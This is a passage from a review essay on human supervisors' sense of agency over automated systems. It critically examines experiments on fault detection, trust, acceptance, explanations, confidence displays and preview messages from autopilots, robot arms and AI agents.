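Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) brought this method closer to real work in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*. They recorded EEG while people supervised a simulated system for avoiding conflicts between aircraft. The system responded wrongly 40 per cent of the time. EEG studies need many errors because researchers have to average the recordings across them. However, no pilot would become complacent about an autopilot that was wrong so often, so such an experiment can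 show how people detect a system's errors but not why they stop looking for them.

The same difficulty affects d′. If a system performs 100 manoeuvres and 10 of them are faulty, a supervisor's estimated d′ of 1.7 has a standard error of about 0.5. With 40 faults, the standard error falls to about 0.3, but the system no longer resembles one that people would trust. To keep faults rare and still estimate d′ precisely, experimenters need to test many people or observe each person for a long time.

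### Supervisors who have to take over

Research on supervisors themselves began with the out-of-the-loop problem, and its usual starting point is an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to reach decisions, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

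People who kept more control coped better, and they presumably felt more in control too, which fits the agency hypothesis. But they also had to gather and use information themselves, which would have kept them better informed whatever they felt. In addition, the experiment measured how quickly people decided after a failure, and a supervisor can be slow to decide even if she notices the failure at once.

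van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, gave supervisors more information without more control. Their 22 participants, students with no experience of the task, monitored a simulated dynamic positioning system, which uses a vessel's propellers and thrusters to keep it in place. They watched nine values, including wind strength, wave height and thruster power. At the end of each scenario, a loud alarm told them to respond as quickly as possible. In some scenarios an interruption had taken them away from the display, and in some a support tool pointed out which values had changed.

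The tool helped participants recover their situation awareness after an interruption, so part of the difficulty of taking over is a lack of information, which better displays can reduce. Without an interruption, the tool unexpectedly increased their workload. However, because an alarm alerted participants to the problem, the experiment tested how well they understood it rather than whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

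Wen and colleagues suggest that drivers who feel no agency may treat a partially automated car, which needs their constant supervision, as if it would alert them when they had to take over. They mention reports of Tesla drivers falling asleep while using Autopilot. Those drivers may well have felt no agency, but they may also have been bored or trusted the car too much, and a report that someone fell asleep isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

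### Wandering thoughts

A supervisor can watch the display while thinking about something else. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, reviewed research on mind wandering and the out-of-the-loop problem and argued that the two are closely related. When people's minds wander, they perceive less of their surroundings and process what they perceive less thoroughly. Mind wandering would be a direct way for automation to cause missed faults.

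Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) then tested whether reliable automation encourages mind wandering. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, they had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered around obstacles. Each supervised a more reliable and a less reliable version for 45 minutes. Participants reported whether they were focused, thinking about the task in some other way or thinking about something unrelated.

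Mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the autopilot was, but it did affect how engaged participants were in the task. This is some evidence against complacency as the cause, though sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability.

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that automation may also make the mind wander because people lose their sense of agency. Comparing two levels of reliability cannot test that idea. An experimenter would have to compare the thoughts of people who steer, or feel as if they are steering, with those of people who only watch. Even then, steering might keep people's thoughts on the task by giving them something to do, whether or not they felt in control.

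### Testing whether agency explains the lapses

None of these experiments tests whether automation makes people miss faults by weakening their sense of agency. The experiments on attention and brain responses vary control or the social situation, but participants don't have to find a machine's faults. The studies of takeover and mind wandering do involve people supervising automation, but they explain performance through awareness, information and attention. In 2022, Pagliari and colleagues still called agency a "potential mediator".

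To test for mediation, researchers have to measure agency and fault detection in the same people. Let *a* be the change in felt agency that automation causes, and *b* the change in d′ that goes with each additional point of felt agency among people using the same level of automation. Then

total change in d′ = direct change + (*a* × *b*).

Suppose automation lowers ratings of agency by 2 points and d′ by 0.5, and *b* is 0.1. The drop in agency then causes 0.2 of the loss in d′ (2 × 0.1), and the other 0.3 has other causes. If *b* were zero, the drop in agency would cause none of the loss.

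A positive *b* would not prove that a weaker feeling of control makes people monitor worse, because the experimenter assigns the level of automation but not how people feel about it. People who catch more faults may feel more in control as a result, just as players who succeed at a game rate their control higher. Distraction could also affect both measures. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2016), in *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency*, asked people to control a moving dot for ten seconds while remembering three or seven digits. When people had no set goal, they felt less sense of agency with seven digits than with three. A supervisor may therefore feel less in control because she is not paying attention, which is the reverse of the agency hypothesis.

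Researchers have used such analyses in other tasks. Gibson, Trost and Wang (2025), in *Can voluntary attention control be elicited and detected in the lab?*, used mediation analysis to relate intention, agency and performance in 720 people who shifted their attention in response to cues. A study of people supervising automated systems might need a sample of similar size. *Perception and control* compared how sensitively people noticed gaining and losing control with how well they adapted to a new motor task. Both kinds of sensitivity mattered to performance, but in different ways. However, someone can be good at noticing a loss of control without usually feeling in control.

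A direct test would also have to exclude the rival explanations, which predict different patterns of failure:

- **Boredom** should lower d′ and lengthen detection times as a shift goes on, and a break should help. A supervisor can be bored while feeling entirely in charge.
- **Complacency** should grow with the reliability of the system. It would raise c if she gives the system the benefit of the doubt, and lower d′ if she stops looking at the display.
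- **Lack of information** should lower d′ even in a supervisor who is alert and suspicious, and a better display should restore it without any change in her role.
- **Lost practice** should mainly affect what she does after noticing a fault. It takes weeks or months to develop, so a loss that appears within an hour must have another cause.

These explanations cover much of what researchers have observed, and at least the one based on information has direct experimental support. The experiments with another player come closest to isolating an additional effect of agency, and they suggest that one is possible. But they measured brain responses, and it is too early to count a weak sense of agency among the established causes of poor monitoring until someone finds the same effect in d′ or detection times.

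### When feeling in control lowers vigilance

A strong feeling of control might even make monitoring worse. People hardly watch their own hand as they reach for a bottle. *Control over self and others’ face* describes such well-practised control as needing no attention until something unexpected, such as a muscle twitch or a disturbance on the screen, causes a mismatch that stands out. But people exploring an unfamiliar object attend to it because they don't yet know whether they control it. The students in the search task had only 2 to 3.5 seconds to move their circles, so they may still have been exploring. With more time, they might have stopped paying special attention to the circle they controlled.

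For a supervisor, the effect would then depend on the kind of fault. Suppose a pilot feels fully in control and expects the aircraft to hold its heading. If it banks sharply to the left, she will probably notice at once because she expected it to fly straight. If a faulty sensor makes the autopilot lose height slowly while the display shows a constant altitude, she sees nothing unexpected, and feeling in control gives her a reason not to check. A pilot who felt less sure of her control might compare the altitude with a second instrument.

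If she comes to see the autopilot's decisions as her own, she may also become less willing to call them mistakes. That would raise her threshold for reporting a fault (c) but leave her sensitivity to faults (d′) unchanged. An experiment on restoring the sense of agency should therefore include slow, subtle faults as well as obvious ones, and report false alarms along with hits.

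## How the feeling of control relates to trust, reliance and acceptance

The agency hypothesis predicts that a supervisor who doesn't feel in charge will monitor the machine poorly and resist its decisions. Pagliari and colleagues think designers can reduce this resistance by having the system explain itself.

### From explanation to acceptance

In one model, explaining a system's decisions strengthens users' sense of agency, which makes them more willing to accept the system. The explanation is mainly a statement of what the system intends, and it can be more or less abstract. An autopilot could report its goal (to avoid the other aircraft), the action it has chosen (a right turn) or the detailed movements that will carry out the turn. It could also report how confident it is that the action will achieve the goal.

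Pagliari and colleagues expect this to work because a supervisor who knows the system's intention can predict what will happen and compare the result with her prediction. The explanation might also help before the result appears, much as people feel more in control when an action is easy to select. They suggest this model but did not test it.

To test the first link, an experimenter would give some people an explanation and others an equally long message with no useful content. The system would have to make the same decisions for both groups and succeed equally often, because success alone makes people feel more in control. Both groups would also need the same power to intervene. If the people who received the explanation reported feeling more in control, the explanation would be the likely cause.

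The second link, between agency and acceptance, is as hard to test as the link between agency and monitoring, because the experimenter has to change how much agency people feel without changing anything else. Beyer and colleagues came close to this by having another player present. A similar method could show whether people who feel less agency also become less willing to accept a machine's decisions.

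An explanation could raise felt agency and acceptance separately, so measuring both afterwards is not enough to show that one affects the other. Pagliari and colleagues mention research on recommendation systems in which explanations made the recommended items more persuasive and increased users' trust and satisfaction. People may accept a decision because the explanation makes it sound sensible, whether or not they feel in control of it. The experiments by Le Goff and by Vantrepotte that Pagliari and colleagues cite in support of the model changed what the system told people, so the results could fit either account.

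Causation could also run the other way. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on every question, including the one about control. A correlation between two sets of ratings is therefore not enough evidence for the model.

### Control and trust in a fictional legal case

Pagliari and colleagues hope that restoring people's sense of agency will also increase their confidence in the system's decisions. If so, people should trust a system less when it leaves them less control. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found the opposite in a vignette experiment, where participants read and judge a short fictional case.

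They randomly assigned 300 adults aged 18 to 35, none of them legal experts, to one of three versions of a legal decision. In the first, the AI searched for documents and organised information, while a human reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation. In the second, the AI wrote a recommendation with reasons, which the reviewer could check, revise or reject. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. All participants learned that the decision had given too little weight to mitigating information and was inappropriate. They then rated the case on seven-point scales:

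| Mean rating | Low AI involvement | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the AI | 3.15 | 3.52 | 3.73 |
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

As AI involvement rose, ratings of control fell and trust in the AI rose. But the scenarios described who had authority. The second version stated that the reviewer could revise or reject the recommendation, and the control questions asked whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override it. The fall in control ratings from 5.07 to 3.32 may mainly show that participants understood the text, as Liu and Li acknowledge. Participants also rated the control of a fictional reviewer, so the experiment does not show how people's own sense of agency affects their trust.

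The rise in trust was much smaller than the fall in control. The version of the story explained about 7 per cent of the variation in trust, compared with 50 per cent for control, and the difference in trust between the second and third versions was not significant. Trust stayed below the midpoint of 4 in every group, so participants who read about the most powerful AI distrusted it slightly less than the others did. Perhaps participants who read that the AI did most of the analysis assumed that somebody considered it capable. The experiment can't test this idea, because the AI's task, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene all changed together between versions.

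Across all 300 participants, control and trust had a weak negative correlation of −0.16, which comes from differences between the groups. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, the average correlation among people who read the same version was only about 0.04. Among readers of the same story, those who thought the reviewer had more control were therefore hardly more or less likely to trust the AI. The results do not support the idea that control and trust rise together, but they are also poor evidence that losing control makes people trust a machine more.

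### Trust in AI agents

Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, surveyed 312 people in China about generative AI systems they had used to help them develop software in the previous six months. None were professional programmers, and each answered a single questionnaire with seven-point scales.

Gong and Gong analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates an assumed network of relationships between several scales at once. They assumed that three impressions of the agent affect how reliable it seems, and that its apparent reliability then affects trust. The impressions were whether users could follow its reasoning (explainability), whether it kept to their goals and instructions (intention alignment) and whether they could control it (sense of agency). The standardised coefficients below show by how many standard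 deviations the model expects one scale to change when another rises by one standard deviation:

| Impression of the agent | Path to apparent reliability | Indirect path to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.601 | 0.431 |
| Intention alignment | 0.476 | 0.341 |
| Sense of agency | 0.091 | 0.066 |

Apparent reliability was strongly associated with trust (path coefficient 0.716). The sense of agency had a small, significant association with apparent reliability (p = 0.041), but its indirect path to trust was not quite significant (p = 0.052, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.0003 to 0.135). Gong and Gong therefore concluded that the data did not support this indirect path.

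Felt agency and trust were still modestly correlated, at 0.23, which is unlikely to be chance in a sample of this size. The model had no direct path from agency to trust, so it tested only whether people who feel in control trust an agent more because they find it more reliable. Most of the correlation must come from something else, possibly just a tendency to give favourable answers throughout the questionnaire.

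The survey also gives little support to the first link in Pagliari and colleagues' model, that explanations strengthen the sense of agency. If they did, people who find an agent easy to understand should also tend to feel more in control of it, but the correlation between explainability and agency was −0.04. Explainability did correlate with trust (0.49). These figures better fit the rival account, in which understanding an agent's reasoning makes it seem reliable and agency plays little part.

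However, the questionnaire does not closely match the model. Its questions about agency covered whether users could interrupt the agent, edit parts of its output and steer the final result. They measured how much actual control people thought they had, which may depend mainly on the buttons a tool provides. Someone could have every opportunity to intervene and still not feel that the agent's work was her doing. The trust scale has a similar problem. One of its three items concerned whether the agent was reliable, which probably inflates the path from apparent reliability to trust. Another concerned whether users tended to rely on the agent's recommendations, which mixes trust with reliance.

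All the results are correlations between answers people gave at one time about different tools and tasks, so they can't show what would happen if a designer added an explanation or a stop button. Gong and Gong suggest that being able to intervene may increase people's confidence in themselves rather than in the AI. A user who can correct the code may expect the project to succeed even if she thinks the agent often makes mistakes, and having to correct the code repeatedly would remind her of those mistakes.

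### Giving up control for better results

Acceptance also depends on what people get in return for giving up control. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested this in three experiments. The paper gives a total of 841 participants, but the reported samples of 211, 210 and 210 add up to 631.

In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income in the stock market and choosing between an algorithm and a human expert to make the decisions. The algorithm and the expert each either left the participant the final say or invested the money automatically, and each offered an estimated return of 3 or 21 per cent. Each participant saw one of the 16 possible pairs and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

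The second experiment repeated the choice with real money. Participants received £1, learned that the investment could make a profit or a loss, chose the algorithm or the expert, and then rated their preference. If the option they chose gave them the final say, they could still withdraw from the investment. In the third experiment, participants imagined choosing an algorithm or a human expert to find them a romantic partner, with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy.

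The table shows how many points the average rating moved towards the algorithm when the algorithm offered better results or left people the final say:

| Experiment | Better results | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Investing, with £1 | 2.0 | No significant effect |
| Dating, imagined | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The corresponding changes for the human expert were similar in size, so people valued results and control in much the same way whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. They had no significant overall preference for either in the investment experiments, but slightly preferred the human in the dating experiment.

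Control evidently matters to acceptance, but how much depends on the decision. It makes sense that control would matter less in choosing an investment, where most people want the same thing, than in choosing a partner, where people may know things about their own taste that no expert does. They may also care about choosing a partner themselves, even if the algorithm would choose just as well.

The size of the benefits could also explain part of the difference. The better investment offered seven times the return of the worse one, while the better dating service was right 95 times out of 100 instead of 75. If the returns had been 9 and 10 per cent, participants might have cared more about having the final say than about the extra profit. In the second experiment, participants could lose no more than the £1 they had just been given, so the result is weak evidence of how people would invest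 their savings.

Schaap and colleagues varied actual control, or at least the promise of it, and did not measure how much in control participants felt. Their experiments therefore show how much people value having the final say when they choose a service, but not whether feeling in control makes existing users more willing to accept a system's decisions. The results suggest that designers can't rely on a stronger feeling of control to win acceptance when people care mainly about the result, though it might help more with personal decisions.

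Schaap and colleagues analysed preference ratings as their outcome, even in the experiment with real money. This matters because, as they note, earlier forecasting research found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether they used it.

### How much assistance people choose

An experiment with a robot arm recorded what people did as well as what they said. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, participants reported less agency with more assistance. The system combined the direction they chose with a joystick and the direction the robot had calculated:

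movement = α × robot's direction + (1 − α) × user's direction.

The person steered alone at α = 0, and the robot determined the direction at α = 1. Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the person used the joystick, so they could always stop it.

In the first part of the experiment, the researchers set α themselves and participants rated their agency. The arm tended to take a longer path in trials where participants reported more agency (r = 0.52). This correlation pools trials from five levels of assistance, and more assistance both shortened the path and lowered agency. It therefore shows a trade-off between control and efficiency, but it doesn't show that feeling in control made anyone steer worse. In some trials with high assistance, the arm took a nearly ideal path and participants still rated their agency above the neutral point of the scale.

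In the second part, participants could turn a dial at any time to choose the level of assistance. Each of the 24 people grasped a water bottle four times and a golf ball on a tee four times, making 192 trials. They turned the assistance off in only about 5 per cent of the trials, less often than would be expected if they mainly wanted to feel in control. In about 20 per cent they chose an average level close to full assistance, and in 54 per cent the average was at or near 0.5.

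The dial was already at 0.5 when each trial began. Many participants may have left it there because they had no strong preference or were busy with the joystick. In two thirds of the trials they did not change the level during the grasp, and in only 16 per cent did they change it enough to notice. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced the result. They could have seen how far people were willing to turn the dial to get the level they wanted by varying the starting position.

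The choice of assistance directly measures reliance in this task, but the experiment does not link it to felt agency. Participants rated their agency only in the first part, when they could not adjust the assistance, so it is unknown whether those who felt the greatest loss of control were the ones who later reduced the assistance.

Other studies that the paper cites suggest that some people do accept worse performance to keep control. In one, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy required significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In another, people who could customise the assistance chose settings that performed worse than the optimal one, even after trying it. Users of a feeding robot also tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control. People who depend on such a robot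 every day may value doing things for themselves more than volunteers picking up a golf ball in a laboratory do.

### Why trust, reliance and acceptance come apart

Trust is an expectation about the machine, but reliance also depends on the alternatives to using it. An overloaded pilot may therefore use an autopilot she does not much trust, and may take over again if her workload falls, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed. If a procedure requires her to use the autopilot, her use of it is weak evidence of trust.

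Acceptance also depends on what people want from the activity. The people with spinal cord injuries had no obvious reason to doubt that the autonomous arm saved them effort, but they were more satisfied when they controlled it themselves. They may have trusted the arm completely but disliked having it do everything.

A feeling of control can affect trust, reliance and acceptance differently. Suppose a company adds a stop button to a delivery robot and tells the robot's supervisor about it. The button doesn't make the robot better at avoiding pedestrians, so she has no reason to trust its steering more. But letting it drive now seems less risky to her because she expects to be able to stop it in time. She may rely on it more and become more willing to use it, while her trust stays the same. Her trust could even fall if she has to use the button and learns how often the robot goes wrong.

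This would help explain why felt agency was so weakly related to apparent reliability in Gong and Gong's survey. It also fits an earlier experiment, cited by Schaap and colleagues, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. In such cases control partly replaces trust. High trust can also make control seem less important, as it may have for the investors who hoped for a 21 per cent return.

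The stop button makes greater reliance reasonable only if it works and the supervisor notices the danger in time. If she only feels that she could intervene, she may take the same additional risk without the protection. Measuring her trust, reliance and acceptance can't show which is the case, because all three could be the same with a working button as with a useless one.

### When more acceptance is a gain

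More acceptance helps only where the system is right. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A supervisor accepts or rejects each one. In this invented example, a designer can add one of two explanations. The persuasive one makes every decision sound more convincing, while the informative one helps her recognise which decisions are wrong:

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | All decisions accepted |
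|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 720 | 30 | 750 |
| Persuasive explanation | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Informative explanation | 765 | 10 | 775 |

The persuasive explanation wins on total acceptance, but it lets through ten more errors than no explanation at all. Whether it is still worth having depends on the cost of those errors. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are right, *B* the benefit of accepting a right decision instead of rejecting it, and *C* the cost of accepting a wrong one instead of rejecting it. An explanation that raises acceptance equally for right and wrong decisions does more good than harm only if

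*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If 90 per cent of decisions are right, the condition holds as long as *C* is less than nine times *B*. That is probably true of film recommendations. But when a system selects headings for an aircraft, rejecting a good heading might delay the flight by a few minutes, while accepting a bad one might cause a collision. The persuasive explanation would then do harm, even though the system is usually right and the supervisor prefers that explanation.

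An informative explanation helps a user tell the system's right decisions from its wrong ones, whereas a persuasive explanation mostly makes her less ready to object. Experimenters can't tell which has happened if they ask only whether people find the system useful and satisfying. Counting how often people follow its advice doesn't help either, unless the experimenters also know when the advice was wrong.

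Pagliari and colleagues warn that the line between explanation and manipulation can be thin, and that an explanation should not lead operators to accept an algorithm's proposals "without discussion". They want explanations to help people understand the algorithm's goals and how it works towards them. But their model ends with acceptance, so a persuasive explanation would count as a success if people also felt more in control.

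None of the four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether people accepted the right decisions and rejected the wrong ones. Liu and Li's participants judged a single decision that they knew was wrong, so trusting the AI more was hardly an improvement. Schaap and colleagues told participants what return to expect and later paid 21 per cent to everyone who had gone through with the real investment. Customers of a real investment service have to judge the promised return themselves, and the final say protects them only if they can recognise a bad investment. To find out whether a stronger sense of agency helps people do this, researchers would have to include known errors among a system's decisions and record separately how often people accept the good and the bad ones.

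## Priming and advance information about what the system will do

A supervisor who reads that the autopilot is about to turn right will already be thinking of a right turn when it happens. In Wegner's theory, thinking of an event just before it happens is one condition for feeling that one caused it. A short message might therefore restore some of her sense of agency without returning any of the work to her. The idea comes from laboratory experiments in which people moved a cursor, pressed keys or kept still, and a few studies have since tried it with machines that make their own decisions.

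### Thoughts that come just before an event

In *Apparent mental causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people jointly move a cursor over a screen of small pictures and stop it about every 30 seconds. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters and, on some trials, forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture. The other, the real participant, heard the name of that picture through headphones. Participants were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they heard the name one or five seconds before the stop than if they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

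This suggests that a preview message has to come within seconds of the event to affect how much in control a supervisor feels. But a message timed this way could come too late for her to intervene. One second is long enough to read "turning right", but hardly long enough to look for traffic on the right and disconnect the autopilot.

In *On the inference of personal authorship*, Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) primed the effect of an action. A participant and a computer each had a square moving rapidly around a display. The participant pressed a key to stop the movement and then saw a position where either square could have stopped. Participants felt more strongly that they had caused the stop if the experimenters had briefly flashed that position just beforehand. Further experiments suggested that the flash did not work by giving them the goal of stopping there.

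In both experiments, participants could not tell who had caused the outcome, so a small cue could sway their judgement. A supervisor usually knows that the autopilot is flying, and these results give no reason to think a message would convince her otherwise.

The mirror experiment in *Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) is closer to supervision because the participants did nothing themselves. They still reported more agency over another person's gestures if they heard an instruction before each one. But the other person's arms appeared where their own would have been, whereas an autopilot doesn't resemble its supervisor's body. The participants also heard instructions, which the arms then seemed to obey. Hearing "Turn right" might make a supervisor feel that the aircraft is doing what she has in mind, but hearing "I am going to turn right" reminds her that the machine made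 the decision.

### Primes that make an action easier to choose

A separate line of experiments, which Pagliari and colleagues review, primed the action instead of its effect. Wenke, Fleming and Haggard (2010) asked people to press a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just before it, another arrow flashed too briefly to notice, pointing the same way or the opposite way. Each key press produced a colour, and people rated how much control they had over the different colours. They felt more control when the hidden arrow had matched their response. The hidden arrow alone did not predict the colour, so it can't have worked by helping people predict the colour.

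In *Sense of control depends on fluency of action selection, not motor performance* (2012), Chambon and Haggard found that people felt more control after a matching arrow even when the arrows were timed so that matching ones slowed responses. People therefore could not have been taking a faster response as a sign of control. Chambon and Haggard concluded that the feeling depends on how easily people select the action, not on how fast they respond.

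Sidarus, Chambon and Haggard then varied how likely each effect was. People felt more control over expected effects than unexpected ones, as the comparator model predicts. Making the choice easier with hidden arrows raised their ratings of control only when the effect was unexpected.

This result is slightly worrying for automation, because an interface that makes a command easy to choose could leave an operator feeling in control of an outcome she did not foresee, just when she ought to ask what went wrong. If a preview message leads her to expect the outcome, the ease of choosing should have little effect on her feeling of control.

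It is hard to say how far to trust the priming effects. Haggard co-wrote all three studies of hidden arrows, so they are not independent replications, although they varied the design in useful ways. The experiments that made choices harder during a continuous task, described earlier, fit the same explanation without using hidden primes. It is well established that hidden arrows speed up or slow down responses, but their effect on ratings of control has been tested much less. Psychologists have also had trouble replicating many older studies in which subtle cues supposedly changed people's behaviour, so the experiments by Wegner and Aarts need large, preregistered replications before designers base cockpit displays on them.

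### From a hidden prime to a message on a screen

Even if all these effects are real, a message that an operator reads is very different from a hidden arrow. The arrow helps a participant choose her own action, but a supervisor watching an autopilot has no action to choose. The participant also doesn't know the arrow was there, so she has no reason to credit anything but herself for the ease of her choice. A message comes openly from the machine and draws the operator's attention to the machine as the cause of what follows. On Wegner's account, this should make her less inclined to credit herself.

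Unlike a hidden arrow, a message can also give the operator reasons to disagree. If she reads "turning right to 090" and knows that another aircraft is there, she can object. This may be the message's main benefit, in which case the benefit has little to do with priming.

The hidden-arrow experiments support helping an operator choose when she still has to act, for example by highlighting the command she most likely needs. Support for preview messages comes from the studies in which people heard or saw the effect beforehand, especially the mirror experiment. In the early robot game, however, showing players what the robot was about to do did not make them feel more in control. But those players were steering, and outside cues may matter less to people who get feedback from their own movements.

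### Messages from an autopilot

Le Goff and colleagues ran two experiments on aircraft supervision to test messages that told people what the system was about to do. They predicted that acceptance would rise together with control and performance. In their abstract, they report that the messages improved acceptance and performance. They don't list control among the results there, but they conclude that the approach could help maintain a high sense of control in supervisory tasks.

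Pagliari and colleagues, who include Le Goff's co-author Berberian, describe the findings more strongly in their review, writing that the messages improved the supervisors' sense of control as well as acceptance. They also cite the work as showing that a weaker sense of agency directly affects acceptance, but the messages could have raised acceptance just by giving people more information.

The improvement in performance may be the most important result, because most of the evidence that agency affects monitoring comes from tasks that involve no supervision. But here too, information alone could explain the improvement. A person who knows that a right turn is coming can prepare for it, look in the right place and respond sooner, whether or not she feels more in control. Better performance also doesn't necessarily mean better monitoring, because someone can respond faster to correct manoeuvres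 without catching more of the faulty ones.

### Showing how sure the system is

A system can also display how confident it is in its decision. In an experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues (2022), reported in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, participants had to avoid obstacles. They could choose the direction in some conditions but not in others, and the system either showed or did not show its confidence in that direction.

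When systems showed their confidence, participants felt a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better. They also viewed those systems more favourably. This supports the remedy more directly than Le Goff's abstract does, because the sense of agency itself increased.

However, taking away the choice of direction was also associated with more agency, more confidence and better performance. Vantrepotte and colleagues attribute this to the lower mental load of not having to decide. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agency comes from choosing, but in another experiment that Pagliari and colleagues review, people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one.

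Ease of choice could reconcile the two findings if choosing was pleasant in one task and a burden in the other. Success could also explain the result in the obstacle task, where both kinds of help improved performance. People who hit fewer obstacles would feel more in control whether they were given information or had the decision made for them.

A confidence display can help a supervisor choose which decisions to check, whatever its effect on her sense of agency. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions, 80 with 95 per cent confidence and 20 with 70 per cent confidence. If both figures are accurate, the first group contains 4 errors (80 × 0.05) and the second contains 6 (20 × 0.30). If she has time to check only 20 decisions and recognises every error she checks, she catches 2 errors on average by choosing at random and 6 by checking the low-confidence group.

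In this invented case she catches three times as many errors, although she may feel no more in control. If the confidence figures were unrelated to accuracy, the same strategy would catch only 2 errors. She might feel just as well informed, and she would be worse off if the display made her less inclined to look at the decisions marked 95 per cent.

### Near and distant goals

A system can also announce its intentions at any of three levels. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie calls these distal (the overall goal, such as reaching the station), proximal (the next action, such as turning left at the junction) and motor (the detailed movements of the wheel).

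Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues, including Pacherie, compared levels of explanation in a simulated autonomous driving experiment, which they reported in the conference poster *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction* (2023). Participants' implicit sense of agency was highest when the system explained both its proximal and its distal intentions.

It makes sense that the two would work best together. A passenger who is told both "turning left" and "going to the station" can predict the turn and judge whether it leads to the station. With only the first message she couldn't judge the turn, and with only the second she wouldn't know to expect it. But she could make the same judgement with a map, so this argument is as much about information as about agency.

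The dispute over implicit measures also applies to this result. If the measure was intentional binding, the explanations may only have made it clearer that the car's decision caused the turn, without making the turn feel like the passenger's own.

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, tested a continuous display of intentions at all three levels. Sixty people aged 20 to 35 played a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which the player and a computer-controlled cook share a kitchen and try to complete as many orders as possible in 50 seconds. To complete an order, they put onions and tomatoes in a pot, start the cooking, collect a dish and deliver the meal. Each person played three practice games and then 50 rounds. All players saw the kitchen and the orders, and half also saw what the computer-controlled cook intended to do.

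In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had seen the intentions reported trusting the cook more and thought it had contributed more to the team's performance. They also tended to find the collaboration more fluent, but they did not rate the working relationship better. Team scores rose with practice in both groups and did not differ significantly between them (F = 0.815, p = 0.370).

The evidence for the increase in trust is thinner than it looks. With 30 players in each group, the published statistics fit one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests, which allow for the possibility that a display annoys people or exposes the cook's bad ideas, roughly double the p values:

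| Rating | Published p | Two-sided p | Chance that a player who saw the intentions gave the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook's contribution | 0.019 | 0.04 | 66% |
| Trust | 0.028 | 0.06 | 64% |
| Fluency | 0.056 | 0.11 | 62% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen player from one group scored higher than a randomly chosen player from the other, counting a tie as half. If the display had no effect, this chance would be 50 per cent. The effects are therefore moderate if they are real, and the effect on trust is just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

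The paper's subtitle, "Communication Trumps Performance", overstates the result. Both groups played with the same cook, so the experiment did not compare the effect of better communication with that of a more skilful partner. It suggests only that a display can raise trust without improving the score, which is a more worrying finding for oversight.

Le Guillou and colleagues measured acceptance only indirectly, by how much players thought the cook had contributed. They based this on an experiment in Vantrepotte's dissertation, in which people's choice to delegate control could serve as a measure of acceptance. But choosing to hand over a task is different from judging afterwards that a partner did a lot of it, so a player could fully credit the cook for its share and still prefer to play alone.

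Le Guillou and colleagues did not measure felt control either, and their results give little sign that the display restored it. If players thought the cook had contributed a larger share, they presumably thought their own share was smaller. Players who saw the display also pressed fewer keys than the other group (p = 0.046). Le Guillou and colleagues interpret this as better coordination, because the number of useful actions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a meal, did not fall. Players may instead have paused to read the display. Either way, previews seem to have made them more aware of the machine as a partner, which is different from making its actions feel like their own.

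### Agency or information

Most of the improvements in these studies could be explained by either a restored sense of agency or simply better information. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by comparing two messages that are equally useful for the task. One would announce the system's intention ("turning right in three seconds"). The other would describe the situation without mentioning the system's plan ("conflict ahead, airspace clear to the right").

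If people need only the information, both messages should be about equally helpful for recognising a bad turn. If agency matters as well, the message about the intention should help more, and its advantage should be larger in people whose felt agency rises more. The comparison isn't perfect, because knowing the plan also gives people information. A supervisor who knows that a right turn is coming can prepare for it better.

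Varying the timing of announcements would further test whether felt agency explains the improvement in fault detection. The experiment with the forced stops suggests that people should feel less agency if the announcement comes 30 seconds before the event instead of five. The earlier announcement should be at least as informative, provided that people remember it, because they have longer to check it. If earlier announcements improved fault detection more but increased felt agency less, agency would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

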